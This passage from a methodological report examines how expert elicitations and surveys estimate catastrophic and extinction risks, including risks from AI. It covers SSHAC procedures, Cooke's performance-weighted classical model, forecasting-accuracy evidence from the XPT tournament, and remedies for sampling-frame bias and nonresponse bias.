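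The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) explained these terms in 2012 guidance. The centre is the best estimate, or median. The body is the shape of the distribution around it, where most of the probability lies. The range is the tails, out to the most extreme credible values. NRC's *Guidance for Conducting Expert Elicitation in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Activities* (2024) applies the same aim to technical problems other than earthquakes.

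In the more elaborate SSHAC studies, a team of evaluators gathers data and models and holds a first workshop on the data. At a second workshop, scientists with rival models defend them. The evaluators then build a logic tree, a diagram in which each branch is a weighted model or value, and present it for criticism at a third workshop. A panel of reviewers follows the project throughout and must confirm in writing that the evaluators considered everything relevant.

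The evaluators have full access to the data and must explain how the evidence leads to their conclusions, which is why the NRC says the process is not an opinion poll. "Informed" refers to people who have been through this process, so the evaluators must imagine what their absent colleagues would think if they had also been through it. Some readers still thought the goal was to survey the profession, so in 2012 the NRC reworded it as the centre, body and range of "technically defensible interpretations".

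If the procedure works, the sampling frame hardly matters. The NRC says the choice of evaluators isn't critical as long as they know the subject and are willing to change their minds, because any suitable group should in theory reach the same result. The obvious test would be to have two separate groups assess the same site. A later update of the volcanic hazard at Yucca Mountain, the proposed nuclear waste repository in Nevada, didn't test this because six of its eight experts had sat on the original panel and they also had new data.

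The NRC concedes in its *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (2018) that no quantitative test can prove that a study has captured the centre, body and range. It relies on the reviewers to confirm that the evaluators followed the procedure. In a trial covering two sites in the southeastern United States, experts who began with fairly different maps of earthquake zones ended up with one integrated map. They may have removed differences that were never real, as the NRC believes, but long discussion can also lead people to agree on a mistake.

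For extinction, the hardest step would be deciding which views are defensible. Under the 2018 guidelines, evaluators should discard any interpretation they don't find credible rather than keep it at a low weight to be inclusive. Suppose evaluators give 95% of the weight to models in which AI has a 0.1% chance of causing extinction, and 5% to a model in which the chance is 60%. Their mean is 3.1%, but it falls to 0.1% if they discard the 60% model.

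Seismologists can test at least some of their disagreements against earthquake catalogues and fault studies. Evaluators of extinction risk would have to rely much more on their prior beliefs, so the choice of evaluators would matter a great deal. In the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration on AI, the two sides remained far apart after weeks of argument. The institute hadn't asked them to speak for a wider community, as SSHAC evaluators must, but two panels whose views differed that much would still be unlikely to build the same logic tree.

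### Covering the views without counting them

M. Granger Morgan, a professor of engineering and public policy at Carnegie Mellon University, also distinguishes elicitation from polling. His paper *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* (2014) is about when it makes sense to add experts' probabilities to other evidence for public policy. In *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, a set of slides based partly on that paper, he argues that most elicitations don't need a statistically representative sample, because their purpose is to show the range of responsible judgments in a field. The researcher does have to include people from every major school of thought, and Morgan's own team found them by reading the literature and using its judgment.

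Morgan often interviews experts with a junior colleague who has just reviewed the literature. If an expert's answer conflicts with some group's results, the colleague points this out. Sometimes the expert had forgotten the work and adjusts the answer. More often the expert knows about it and explains why they discount it, perhaps because they doubt how the group calibrates its instrument. A questionnaire that collects only percentages would miss that explanation.

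Morgan generally prefers not to combine experts' answers. If the experts have very different ideas of how the world works, the combined distribution may not represent anyone's judgment. Suppose half of a panel puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% because it expects governments to cope, and the other half puts it at 40% because it expects them to fail. The mean is 20.5%, an estimate that nobody on the panel gave.

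The median has a different problem, because it depends on how many panellists hold each view. If the panel has one advocate for each position, the median depends on how finely the organiser divides the positions. Suppose she identifies five, and their advocates put the chance of catastrophe at 0.1, 1, 5, 20 and 60%. The median is 5%. She then notices that the most sceptical position can be divided into three: AI will never be capable enough, people will always be able to switch it off, and no AI system will have goals of its own. If she invites an advocate of each, and all three say 0.1%, the median falls to 1%.

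A panel can set limits on the median forecast of the whole profession even if nobody knows how many experts belong to each camp. The overall median must lie between the lowest and highest of the camps' own medians, because at least half of every camp, and so at least half of the profession, is at or above the lowest, and at least half is at or below the highest. If the camps' medians were 2%, 3% and 4%, a researcher could quote 3% and be off by at most one percentage point, provided she had found every camp and interviewed typical members of each. If the medians ranged from 0.1% to 60%, the limits would be too wide to be useful, and she would do better to publish each camp's median with the reasons for it.

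The centre of a SSHAC study is also worth quoting because it is a judgment that named people have agreed to defend. They don't reach it by counting the advocates of each model.

### Weighting experts by their answers

A researcher who only wants an accurate forecast has no reason to weight every expert equally. According to Hanea and Nane's *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, the best-known way to take performance into account is Roger Cooke's classical model, which weights experts by how well they answer test questions. The formulas below follow Cooke's *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination*.

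Each expert answers a set of test questions from their own field, often about ten. For each one, the expert gives three values: one that the true answer has a 5% chance of falling below, one with a 50% chance and one with a 95% chance. These values divide the scale into four intervals. If the expert's probabilities are right, the true answers should fall into the intervals with probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%, which the formulas call p1 to p4. The researcher works out the shares that actually fell into each interval, s1 to s4. With N questions, she then calculates

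2N × [s1 × ln(s1 ÷ p1) + s2 × ln(s2 ÷ p2) + s3 × ln(s3 ÷ p3) + s4 × ln(s4 ÷ p4)]

This quantity is zero if the shares match the probabilities, and it grows as they diverge. An empty interval adds nothing. The calibration score is the probability that an expert whose probabilities were right would do at least this badly by chance. The researcher can look it up in a table of the chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. A score near zero means bad luck is an unlikely explanation for the mismatch.

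An expert can be well calibrated but vague, so Cooke adds an information score that rewards narrow ranges. For each question, the researcher chooses a scale wide enough for everyone's values and the true answer, with some room to spare. If the expert's four intervals take up shares w1 to w4 of that scale, the information in the answer is

p1 × ln(p1 ÷ w1) + p2 × ln(p2 ÷ w2) + p3 × ln(p3 ÷ w3) + p4 × ln(p4 ÷ w4)

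An expert's weight is their information score, averaged over all the questions, multiplied by their calibration score. Experts whose calibration score falls below a cut-off get no weight, and the researcher chooses the cut-off that gives the combined forecast the best score.

Suppose Anna and Boris answer the same ten test questions, each on a scale from 0 to 100. To keep the arithmetic short, each of them gives the same three values for every question, and there is no cut-off.

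| | Anna | Boris |
|---|---|---|
| 5%, 50% and 95% values | 20, 50, 80 | 40, 50, 60 |
| True answers in each of the four intervals | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 3, 2, 2, 3 |
| Result of the first formula | 0.89 | 15.0 |
| Calibration score | 0.83 | 0.0018 |
| Information score | 0.23 | 1.15 |
| Product of the two scores | 0.187 | 0.0021 |
| Share of the total weight | 98.9% | 1.1% |

Boris's ranges are a third as wide as Anna's, so his information score is five times hers. But his ranges should have contained about nine of the ten true answers and contained only four, so her calibration score is about 460 times his. Both then estimate the chance that an outbreak will exceed a certain size, Anna at 12% and Boris at 1%. Their combined estimate is 6.5% with equal weights and 11.9% with Cooke's weights.

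Weighting by performance makes the mix of opinions on the panel much less important. If nine colleagues with the same answers and record as Boris joined, the equal-weighted estimate would fall to 2%, but the performance-weighted one would still be 10.9%. The sampling frame matters mainly because it has to include someone with a record like Anna's.

The SSHAC committee expects evaluators to learn from each other during the study, whereas Cooke looks for experts who don't need to learn anything from it. In the most elaborate SSHAC studies, a facilitator can reduce an expert's weight for refusing to act as an impartial evaluator, while Cooke reduces it for wrong answers to the test questions.

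### Do the weights help?

Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, looked at 49 studies that had used the method, with 516 experts on subjects including volcanoes, terrorism and food prices after Brexit. Only 133 of the experts had a calibration score above 5%, whereas about 490 would have if they had all been well calibrated. Still, most of the studies had one or two experts who scored above 5%.

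Giving all experts equal weight makes sense if the differences between them are just luck. To test this, Cooke and colleagues randomly shuffled the answers within each panel a thousand times, so that only luck could separate one member from another. The real panel's average calibration score beat 95% of its shuffled versions in 20 of the 49 studies, whereas luck alone would produce that result in only two or three.

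They also set the weights with 80% of the test questions and scored the combined forecasts on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies, which would happen by chance less than one time in a million. But the equally weighted forecasts were better calibrated on average, with a score of 0.54 against 0.43. Performance weights won because they produced narrower ranges. For someone worried about catastrophe, a narrow range that misses the truth could be a worse mistake than a range that is too wide.

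Cooke invented the method, so independent confirmation of the result would be reassuring. The comparison also measures success only on additional test questions, because the answers to the questions the studies were meant to address usually take too long to arrive. And the weights can be unstable. In a study of sea-level rise with 20 experts and 16 test questions, Cooke's team repeatedly recalculated the weights with three of the questions left out. Eight experts received some weight in at least one trial, and for seven of them the weight ranged from zero to all of the total, depending on which questions were left out.

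### Questions that nobody can set

A test question needs an answer that the researcher can check and the expert doesn't already know. Everyone knows that humanity survived the twentieth century, so questions about past extinction can't separate good forecasters from bad ones. If humanity dies out, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. Survival until 2100 would do little to show who was more accurate, because forecasters who put the risk of extinction at 1% and those who put it at 6% would both have expected humanity to survive.

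Researchers have to use substitutes, such as near-term milestones in AI or the death tolls of past epidemics. One of Cooke's 49 studies asked experts how people's risk of illness depends on the dose of a bioterror agent, which is at least a component of a catastrophe. Using such questions to weight forecasts of extinction assumes that skill is a lasting trait, which the shuffled panels support. It also assumes that skill in forecasting viruses or benchmarks carries over to forecasting how governments behave in a crisis, and from a year or two to most of a century, a connection that Beard and colleagues saw no obvious way to establish.

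Another assumption, about very small probabilities, is hard to test. Ten questions can show that events to which an expert gives a 5% chance really happen 30% of the time, as with Boris, but not whether someone who says 0.1% should have said 1%. If 0.1% is right, we would expect only one of the events in 1,000 separate questions to happen, so a real test would take thousands.

### How good are experts at forecasting?

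The best-known evidence comes from Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Over about two decades, Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. As a group, they did only slightly better than chance and worse than simple statistical rules. They beat undergraduates, but specialists were hardly more accurate than well-informed people forecasting outside their field. Experts who drew on many ideas did better than those who relied on one big idea, and famous experts tended to do worse than lesser-known ones.

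If fame works the same way in other subjects, a panel chosen for its influence, like LEAP, may be a better guide to what ministers hear than to what will happen. Tetlock's finding about big ideas also raises a problem for the study of extinction in general, because people who organise their careers around a single danger, or around debunking it, may be the ones whose forecasts need the most caution.

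Burgman and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, tested whether experts can recognise the best among themselves. They asked specialists to predict how well they and their peers would do on sets of questions, then scored the answers. The specialists largely agreed about who would do well, but their rankings were a poor guide to who did. This is direct evidence against using peer nomination to find accurate forecasters, though nomination may still help researchers find people who know the subject.

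Experts seem to forecast more accurately than the general public. In April 2020, Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter asked 140 British experts in relevant fields and 2,086 members of the public to forecast the effects of COVID-19 by the end of that year. For each of four questions, respondents gave a range that they thought had a 75% chance of containing the true figure. The experts were more accurate than even the most numerate quarter of the public. But their ranges contained the true figure for an average of only 1.8 of the four questions, when they should have contained it for three. They also substantially underestimated the pandemic, even though it had already begun, they knew the subject well, and they were forecasting less than nine months ahead.

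People often give ranges that are too narrow. Morgan reports that across 21 studies with over 10,000 questions, the truth fell outside people's 98% ranges far too often. Physicists have made the same mistake. For more than two decades, the range around the officially recommended value for the speed of light excluded the best value known today.

### Thirty-eight questions from the XPT

The test the Forecasting Research Institute published in September 2025 is the most relevant, because it covers people who also gave probabilities of extinction. By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had an answer. Those 38 concerned AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, and nuclear and biological weapons.

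The average accuracy of superforecasters and of experts forecasting in their own fields was nearly identical. The gap between the best and worst groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, too small to be statistically significant. Educated members of the public did far worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. These figures come from Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

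Both groups underestimated progress in AI, but the superforecasters underestimated it more. The table shows the probabilities each group gave in 2022 to outcomes that later occurred. MATH, MMLU and QuALITY are sets of questions that test AI systems on mathematics, general knowledge and reading long texts, respectively.

| What happened | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
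| AI scores on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| AI scores on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| AI scores on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, and the experts overestimated it more. The experts predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters predicted $4.50, but it actually cost $7.50. For carbon dioxide captured from the air, the experts' median forecast was 60 times the true amount and the superforecasters' was 32 times. The experts had also expected faster change than the superforecasters on AI, where this made their forecasts more accurate.

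On average, individual participants failed to beat a rule that predicted no change or a rule that predicted existing trends would continue. These rules did well partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. Taking the median of many participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but not enough to beat the trend rule. A median also cannot remove an error that nearly everybody shares, such as underestimating AI.

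The institute also compared each participant's accuracy on these questions with their own estimates of risk by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant, so the most accurate forecasters were not clearly more or less worried than the others.

### From 2025 to 2100

The near-zero correlation is good evidence against a strong relationship, in either direction, between forecasting accuracy and views of long-run risk, but a modest one remains possible. With 169 participants, a correlation has to reach about 0.15 to be statistically significant. A score from 38 questions is also partly luck, which makes any real relationship look weaker. If half of the variation in the scores were luck, a true correlation of 0.2 would appear as about 0.14, and the institute would probably have missed it.

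The experts put the chance of extinction through AI at 3%, and the superforecasters put it at 0.38%. The results don't show which group is closer to the truth, because questions that resolve within three years do little to distinguish between such small probabilities. If all 38 questions had been about independent events that each had a 3% chance of happening, there would have been a 31% chance that none happened. In that case, a forecaster who had said 0.38% every time would have looked better than one who had correctly said 3%.

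The success of the no-change rule doesn't support low estimates either. Applied to extinction, the rule would have been right every year so far, and it would stay right until the year extinction happened.

The experts' smaller error on AI is some reason to prefer their forecasts of what AI systems will be able to do. But capability is only the first of the four steps in the extinction scenario. The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030. One, which is again mostly about capability, is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%.

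A researcher who wants an accurate probability of catastrophe by 2100 can justify combining forecasts from many people who know the subject or have a forecasting record, rather than surveying the general public. But the results so far don't justify choosing experts over superforecasters, or the reverse. If she publishes only one group's figure, she is describing that group's opinion, so she needs a sampling frame that shows who the group represents.

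## What can a study do about a doubtful frame?

A researcher without a complete list of experts can still reduce the resulting errors, or at least show how large they might be. The easiest remedies are those the researcher can apply before sending any invitations.

### Saying whom the survey is about

A researcher should start by writing down the target population as a rule that somebody else could apply. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), a professional body for pollsters, expects this of any published survey. Its *Items for Immediate Disclosure* (2026) requires researchers to specify the decision rules that define their population, including places and dates. For example, a study could define its population as "people who have published at least two papers or government reports since 2020 on pathogens that could kill over 10% of humanity" rather than "leading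 biosecurity experts", which is too vague for somebody else to apply.

A study has to set its rule for who counts as an expert before it draws up a list of people to invite. Uuk and colleagues describe the 303 people they invited as their target population. By that definition their list had no coverage error, because it included everyone in the population. They do warn that their results may not hold for experts in general.

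A study can honestly narrow its population to fit its list if it narrows its claims to match. Salganik and Heckathorn, in *Sampling and Estimation in Hidden Populations Using Respondent-Driven Sampling* (2004), give the example of researchers who can get into every brothel. They could study sex workers in brothels, but they would have to make clear that the results don't apply to those who work elsewhere. Similarly, a survey can sample only conference authors, but its press release shouldn't present the results as the views of "AI experts".

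### Several lists, and the people on more than one

A researcher can combine lists to reach people whom a single list would miss. For engineered pandemics, she might combine authors from a citation database with the staff of biosecurity think tanks. But if she draws one name in three from each list, someone on only one list has a 33% chance of an invitation, while someone on both has a 56% chance (1 − 2/3 × 2/3). Well-connected people then count for too much. She can remove duplicates before the draw, or weight the answers of people on both lists by 0.6 (33 ÷ 56). Either way, she needs a record of who is on which list.

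The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many experts there are, by a method called capture-recapture. Suppose one list has 300 names, the other has 200, and 40 people are on both (invented numbers, as in the other worked examples here). The second list includes 40 of the 300 people on the first, or 13%. If it includes the same share of all experts, there are about 1,500 experts (200 ÷ 0.133). The two lists contain 460 different people, so about 1,040 are missing from both.

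The estimate of 1,040 assumes that being on one list doesn't affect a person's chance of being on the other. In practice, think tanks hire people who publish, which inflates the overlap and makes the estimate too low. Two lists from disciplines that rarely mix would make it too high. The estimate still leaves out people who had no chance of being on either list, such as a virologist whose work is secret.

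### Quotas and vague invitations

With a quota, the researcher decides in advance how many answers she wants from each discipline and region, then invites people until she has them. This stops whichever group is easiest to recruit from dominating the panel. A regional quota would have helped AI Impacts, because people in Asia were less likely to respond and respondents who had studied there gave higher estimates of extinction risk.

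To set quotas, the researcher has to know the right share for each group. She also has to assume that the people who accept are typical of their group, which is harder to believe. People from industry joined LEAP at a rate of 3.5%, and at that rate she would need about 570 invitations to fill 20 places. The 20 who accept might be those most interested in catastrophe, but the published table would look the same as if the first 20 people invited had all accepted.

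Keeping the topic out of the invitation, as AI Impacts largely did, helps reduce self-selection within a discipline. It relies on people not looking up the researchers, and respondents who dislike a question can still skip it. The 2023 survey required an answer to the question about AI's long-run effects on humanity before respondents could continue, and Grace and colleagues report that 100% of those who saw it answered. The most often skipped question, about when machines could replace AI researchers, got answers from 90.3%. However, a respondent annoyed by a compulsory question can close the survey or type any number to get past it.

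### Pursuing a random few

Reminders to everyone tend to bring in the people who were nearly willing anyway. In 1946 Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz proposed something else in *The Problem of Nonresponse in Sample Surveys*. The researcher picks a random sample of the people who haven't answered and puts enough effort into them to get nearly all of them. Their answers then stand for everyone who didn't reply:

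estimate = (respondents × their mean + nonrespondents × mean of the follow-up) ÷ number invited

In the earlier example, the true mean for the list of 1,000 researchers was 4.8%. The 140 who answered had a mean of 9.1%, and the 860 who didn't would have averaged 4.1%. If the researcher running the survey picks 86 of the 860 at random, all 86 answer, and their mean is also 4.1%, the estimate is (140 × 9.1 + 860 × 4.1) ÷ 1,000, which is 4.8%. The weights are essential because counting all 226 answers equally would give a mean of 7.2%.

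The method assumes that nearly everyone in the follow-up responds. Suppose only half do, and worried researchers are again more likely to respond, so she hears from 10 of the 14 worried researchers and 33 of the 72 others. The estimate is then 5.9%, which is much better than 9.1% but still too high.

Smith (2009), in *Double Sample to Minimize Bias Due to Non-response in a Mail Survey*, shows that a high response is possible. The first questionnaire went to about 100,000 nurses in California, of whom 27% returned it, and about 65,000 in Pennsylvania, of whom 39% did. Smith's team then drew 1,300 of the nonrespondents at random, offered them money and sent them a shorter questionnaire, and 91% answered. Smith thinks the shorter questionnaire helped most.

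Men made up 6.0% of the Californian nurses who answered the first questionnaire and 10.6% of those in the follow-up, so the combined estimate was 9.4%. The two groups also differed in race and national origin, but they gave their hospitals the same average rating, 2.18 on a four-point scale. A researcher who compared only the kind of facts found in a register would have wrongly expected bias in the ratings. A researcher could just as easily expect no bias where there is one.

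The follow-up also made some results less precise, and nobody could have known which results needed it without doing it. It cut the total error (bias and sampling error together) by about 70% for the share of men in California. But for the hospital ratings, which had no bias to remove, it made the total error over four times as large, because a few hundred nurses now represented nearly three quarters of the people on the list.

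Smith says researchers rarely use the method, partly because they prefer to spend everything on the biggest possible sample, though Thompson, Kaputa and Bechtel, in *Strategies for subsampling nonrespondents for economic programs*, describe it as a feature of many recent surveys that adjust their methods as answers come in. It would suit surveys on extinction because the follow-up might need only one question. Paying 86 people $500 each would cost $43,000, less than half of what AI Impacts spent on payments in 2023. But experts may be harder to persuade than nurses. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 nonrespondents by personal email, apparently without offering money, and only three answered.

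### Keeping a record of referrals

A follow-up needs a list, and some populations don't have one. For these, the sociologist Douglas Heckathorn devised respondent-driven sampling, a form of snowball sampling that keeps enough records to correct for who knows whom. *Respondent-Driven Sampling* (Heckathorn, 1997) presents the method for "hidden" populations, which have no sampling frame and whose members may be at risk if they identify themselves. Researchers have used it mostly for groups such as drug users. Experts on extinction also have no sampling frame, and a few of them, such as the disease specialists who feared for their reputations, come close to meeting the second condition.

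The researcher starts with a few people, known as seeds, and gives each a fixed number of coupons, each numbered, to pass on to others in the population. She pays people for taking part and again for each person they recruit. She uses the coupon numbers to trace who recruited whom, and asks everyone how many people in the population they know.

From this she can work out how large each group is. In the earlier referral example, members of a movement knew 20 people in the field and referred outsiders 20% of the time, so a typical member knew about four outsiders. Outsiders knew 10 people and referred members 10% of the time, so a typical outsider knew one member. Every acquaintance between a member and an outsider has one of each at its ends, so the two counts can only match if there are four outsiders for every member. In general:

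share of members = members known per outsider ÷ (members known per outsider + outsiders known per member)

That gives an estimated member share of 1 ÷ (1 + 4), or 20%, although members made up a third of the referral chain. If members forecast 10% and outsiders forecast 1%, the estimated mean is 2.8%, which is correct, while a simple average of the chain's forecasts is 4%.

The method needs long chains because the first few waves reach only the seeds' friends and their friends' friends. If five seeds and everyone they recruit hand out four coupons each, the sample reaches 105 people after two waves. If everyone hands out one coupon instead, reaching 100 people takes 19 waves, and the choice of seeds matters much less.

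The population also has to form one connected network. If no chain of acquaintances leads from the seeds to a group of weapons engineers, those engineers can't enter the sample, and no weighting can represent them. Salganik and Heckathorn consider the method unsuitable for tax evaders, who have little contact with each other. A bottleneck, where only a few links connect two groups, makes the results erratic. Goel and Salganik (2009) point out that a bottleneck between racial groups could spoil an estimate of the proportion of women. Specialists in nuclear deterrence and in crop failure go to different conferences, so a single chain might stay within one group for a long time.

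Experts probably wouldn't fit the other assumptions well either. The calculation assumes that people recruit at random from everyone they know, but a professor who can pass on only one coupon will think about who deserves it. The calculation also relies on people's own counts of their acquaintances. *A review of reported network degree and recruitment characteristics* (Avery, Macpherson and colleagues, 2021) examined 53 samples with 36,547 participants and found these counts imprecise for people with more than 15 contacts, a group that must include most academics.

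Estimates from respondent-driven sampling vary a lot even when the method is otherwise sound. *HIV Research with Men Who Have Sex with Men (MSM)* describes simulations on 85 known networks in which the variance was typically 5 to 10 times that of a simple random sample. With that variance, 100 referred experts would give an estimate about as precise as 10 to 20 picked at random. Salganik had helped to develop the method, but in *Assessing respondent-driven sampling* (2010), he and Sharad Goel tested it and concluded that, as practised, it might not be suitable for key parts of public health surveillance.

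An expert survey probably wouldn't do better, but keeping records of who recruited whom is still worthwhile. Kruger, Saletta and colleagues (2024) invited 304 people to a study of disinformation and asked them to forward the invitation. Of the 42 participants whose country they report in *Sampling and demographics appendix*, 15 were from Australia. The appendix doesn't show who forwarded the invitation to whom, so readers can't tell whether a few enthusiastic recruiters produced that cluster. Putting a different link in each invitation would have been enough to find out.

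### Reweighting to an unknown share

After collecting the forecasts, a researcher can still change how much each one counts. Suppose experts affiliated with effective altruism put the chance of a catastrophe at 8% on average and other experts put it at 2%. The table shows the overall mean for three possible shares of affiliated experts, starting with the XPT's 42%.

| Share of affiliated experts | Calculation | Overall mean |
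|---|---|---|
| 42% | 0.42 × 8 + 0.58 × 2 | 4.5% |
| 10% | 0.10 × 8 + 0.90 × 2 | 2.6% |
| 70% | 0.70 × 8 + 0.30 × 2 | 6.2% |

Which row is right depends on the target population, which nobody has defined. A share of 70% may be reasonable if the population consists of people who have spent years studying human extinction, but 10% may be too high if it includes every scientist and official who knows something relevant. A researcher who picks one of these shares is choosing a target population and should say so. Alternatively, she can publish the two means and let readers supply their own share.

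Reweighting also assumes that the people who answered are typical of their group. If the unaffiliated experts who answered averaged 2% but all unaffiliated experts would average 1%, the mean with affiliated experts weighted to 10% should be 1.7%, not 2.6%. Reweighting can't correct for a group in which nobody answered. It also reduces precision. If 80 people answer and 42% of them are affiliated, weighting the affiliated share down to 10% gives about the same precision as 56 equally weighted answers.

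### From 6% to 91%

Weighting fills in the missing opinions with those of similar people who answered. The economist Charles Manski is known for a stricter approach, which works out what the data imply without assuming anything about the missing people.

Suppose 15% of the people on a list respond, and 40% of those respondents put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more. That group is 6% of the list (0.15 × 0.40). The share of the whole list that would give such an answer is therefore between 6%, if none of the nonrespondents would, and 91%, if all of them would (6% + 85%).

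These bounds rest only on arithmetic and the assumption that the answers can be taken at face value. They are wide because their width equals the share of people who didn't answer, which is 85 percentage points here. Inviting ten times as many people wouldn't narrow them if the response rate stayed the same. The bounds are useless for the median, which could be anything from 0% to 100% when more than half of the list doesn't answer.

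To get a narrower range, the researcher has to assume something about the people who didn't respond.

| Assumption | Share of the list who would say 10% or more |
|---|---|
| None | 6% to 91% |
| Nonrespondents are no more worried than respondents | 6% to 40% |
| Worried people were between half and twice as likely to respond as the others | 25% to 57% |
| Nonrespondents have the same views as respondents | 40% |

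A newspaper that reports "40% of experts" is relying on the assumption in the last row, usually without knowing it. The assumption in the second row fails if alarmed people are too busy or too constrained by confidentiality to answer, though it may look safe. The third seems the easiest to defend for a survey with a vague invitation, although the factor of two is a guess.

Evidence can also narrow the range, and following up nonrespondents narrows it more than any other remedy here. Suppose the researcher follows up a random sample of them, gets answers from 91% as Smith did, and finds that 30% of those who answer put the chance at 10% or more. That leaves 9% of the nonrespondents, or about 8% of the list, unaccounted for. Without any assumption about their opinions, the range shrinks to 29% to 37%, plus some sampling error.

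These ranges describe only the people on the list. If the list covers 80% of the target population, the range in the first row becomes 5% to 93%.

### What to publish

AAPOR's standards cover samples of volunteers and referrals as well as random ones, so they are a good starting point for a report on such a survey. The left-hand column below combines the 2026 items with those in AAPOR's *Disclosure Standards* of 2021. Under the 2021 standards, researchers publish some details immediately and the rest within 30 days of a request. The right-hand column adds items that would matter for forecasts of catastrophe.

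| AAPOR's requirement | Useful addition |
|---|---|
| The list or method that supplied the sample | The rule for choosing names, and how many people were on more than one list |
| How the researchers contacted people, and what they offered them | The number of people they invited from each discipline, region and type of employer |
| The number of answers from each frame, and on request the figures for working out a response rate | The response rate for each of those groups |
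| The sponsor and the original source of the money | Respondents' own ties to campaigns, funders and AI companies |
| On request, the number of people behind each subgroup result | The mean, median and number of answers for each subgroup, including those with and without such ties |

The last row would have shown how much the XPT's recruitment mattered. But small subgroups raise a privacy problem. Anyone who knows the field could probably identify the only two climate scientists on a panel, so a researcher may have to merge groups. AAPOR also expects researchers to remove identifying details before sharing their data.

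Two existing rules would change how people report expert surveys. According to AAPOR's *Transparency Initiative Update*, organisations in its disclosure scheme must say which part of the target population their frame misses and, if possible, how large that part is. To do this for "AI experts", a team would have to define who counts as one. Under the second rule, researchers who didn't draw their sample at random may give a margin of error only if they explain the statistical model behind it and how they checked its assumptions. Otherwise they must state that they are not giving one, as would be the case for most panels of volunteers.

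Disclosure lets readers reweight the sample and calculate the bounds themselves. It doesn't improve the sample, and AAPOR's *Transparency Initiative* doesn't judge the quality of the methods its members disclose.

None of these remedies corrects for selection into the field, because people who found the arguments weak and took up something else aren't on any list of extinction specialists. Adding a list from a neighbouring subject would bring in some of them, but most of the people it added would have thought much less about extinction than the specialists have.
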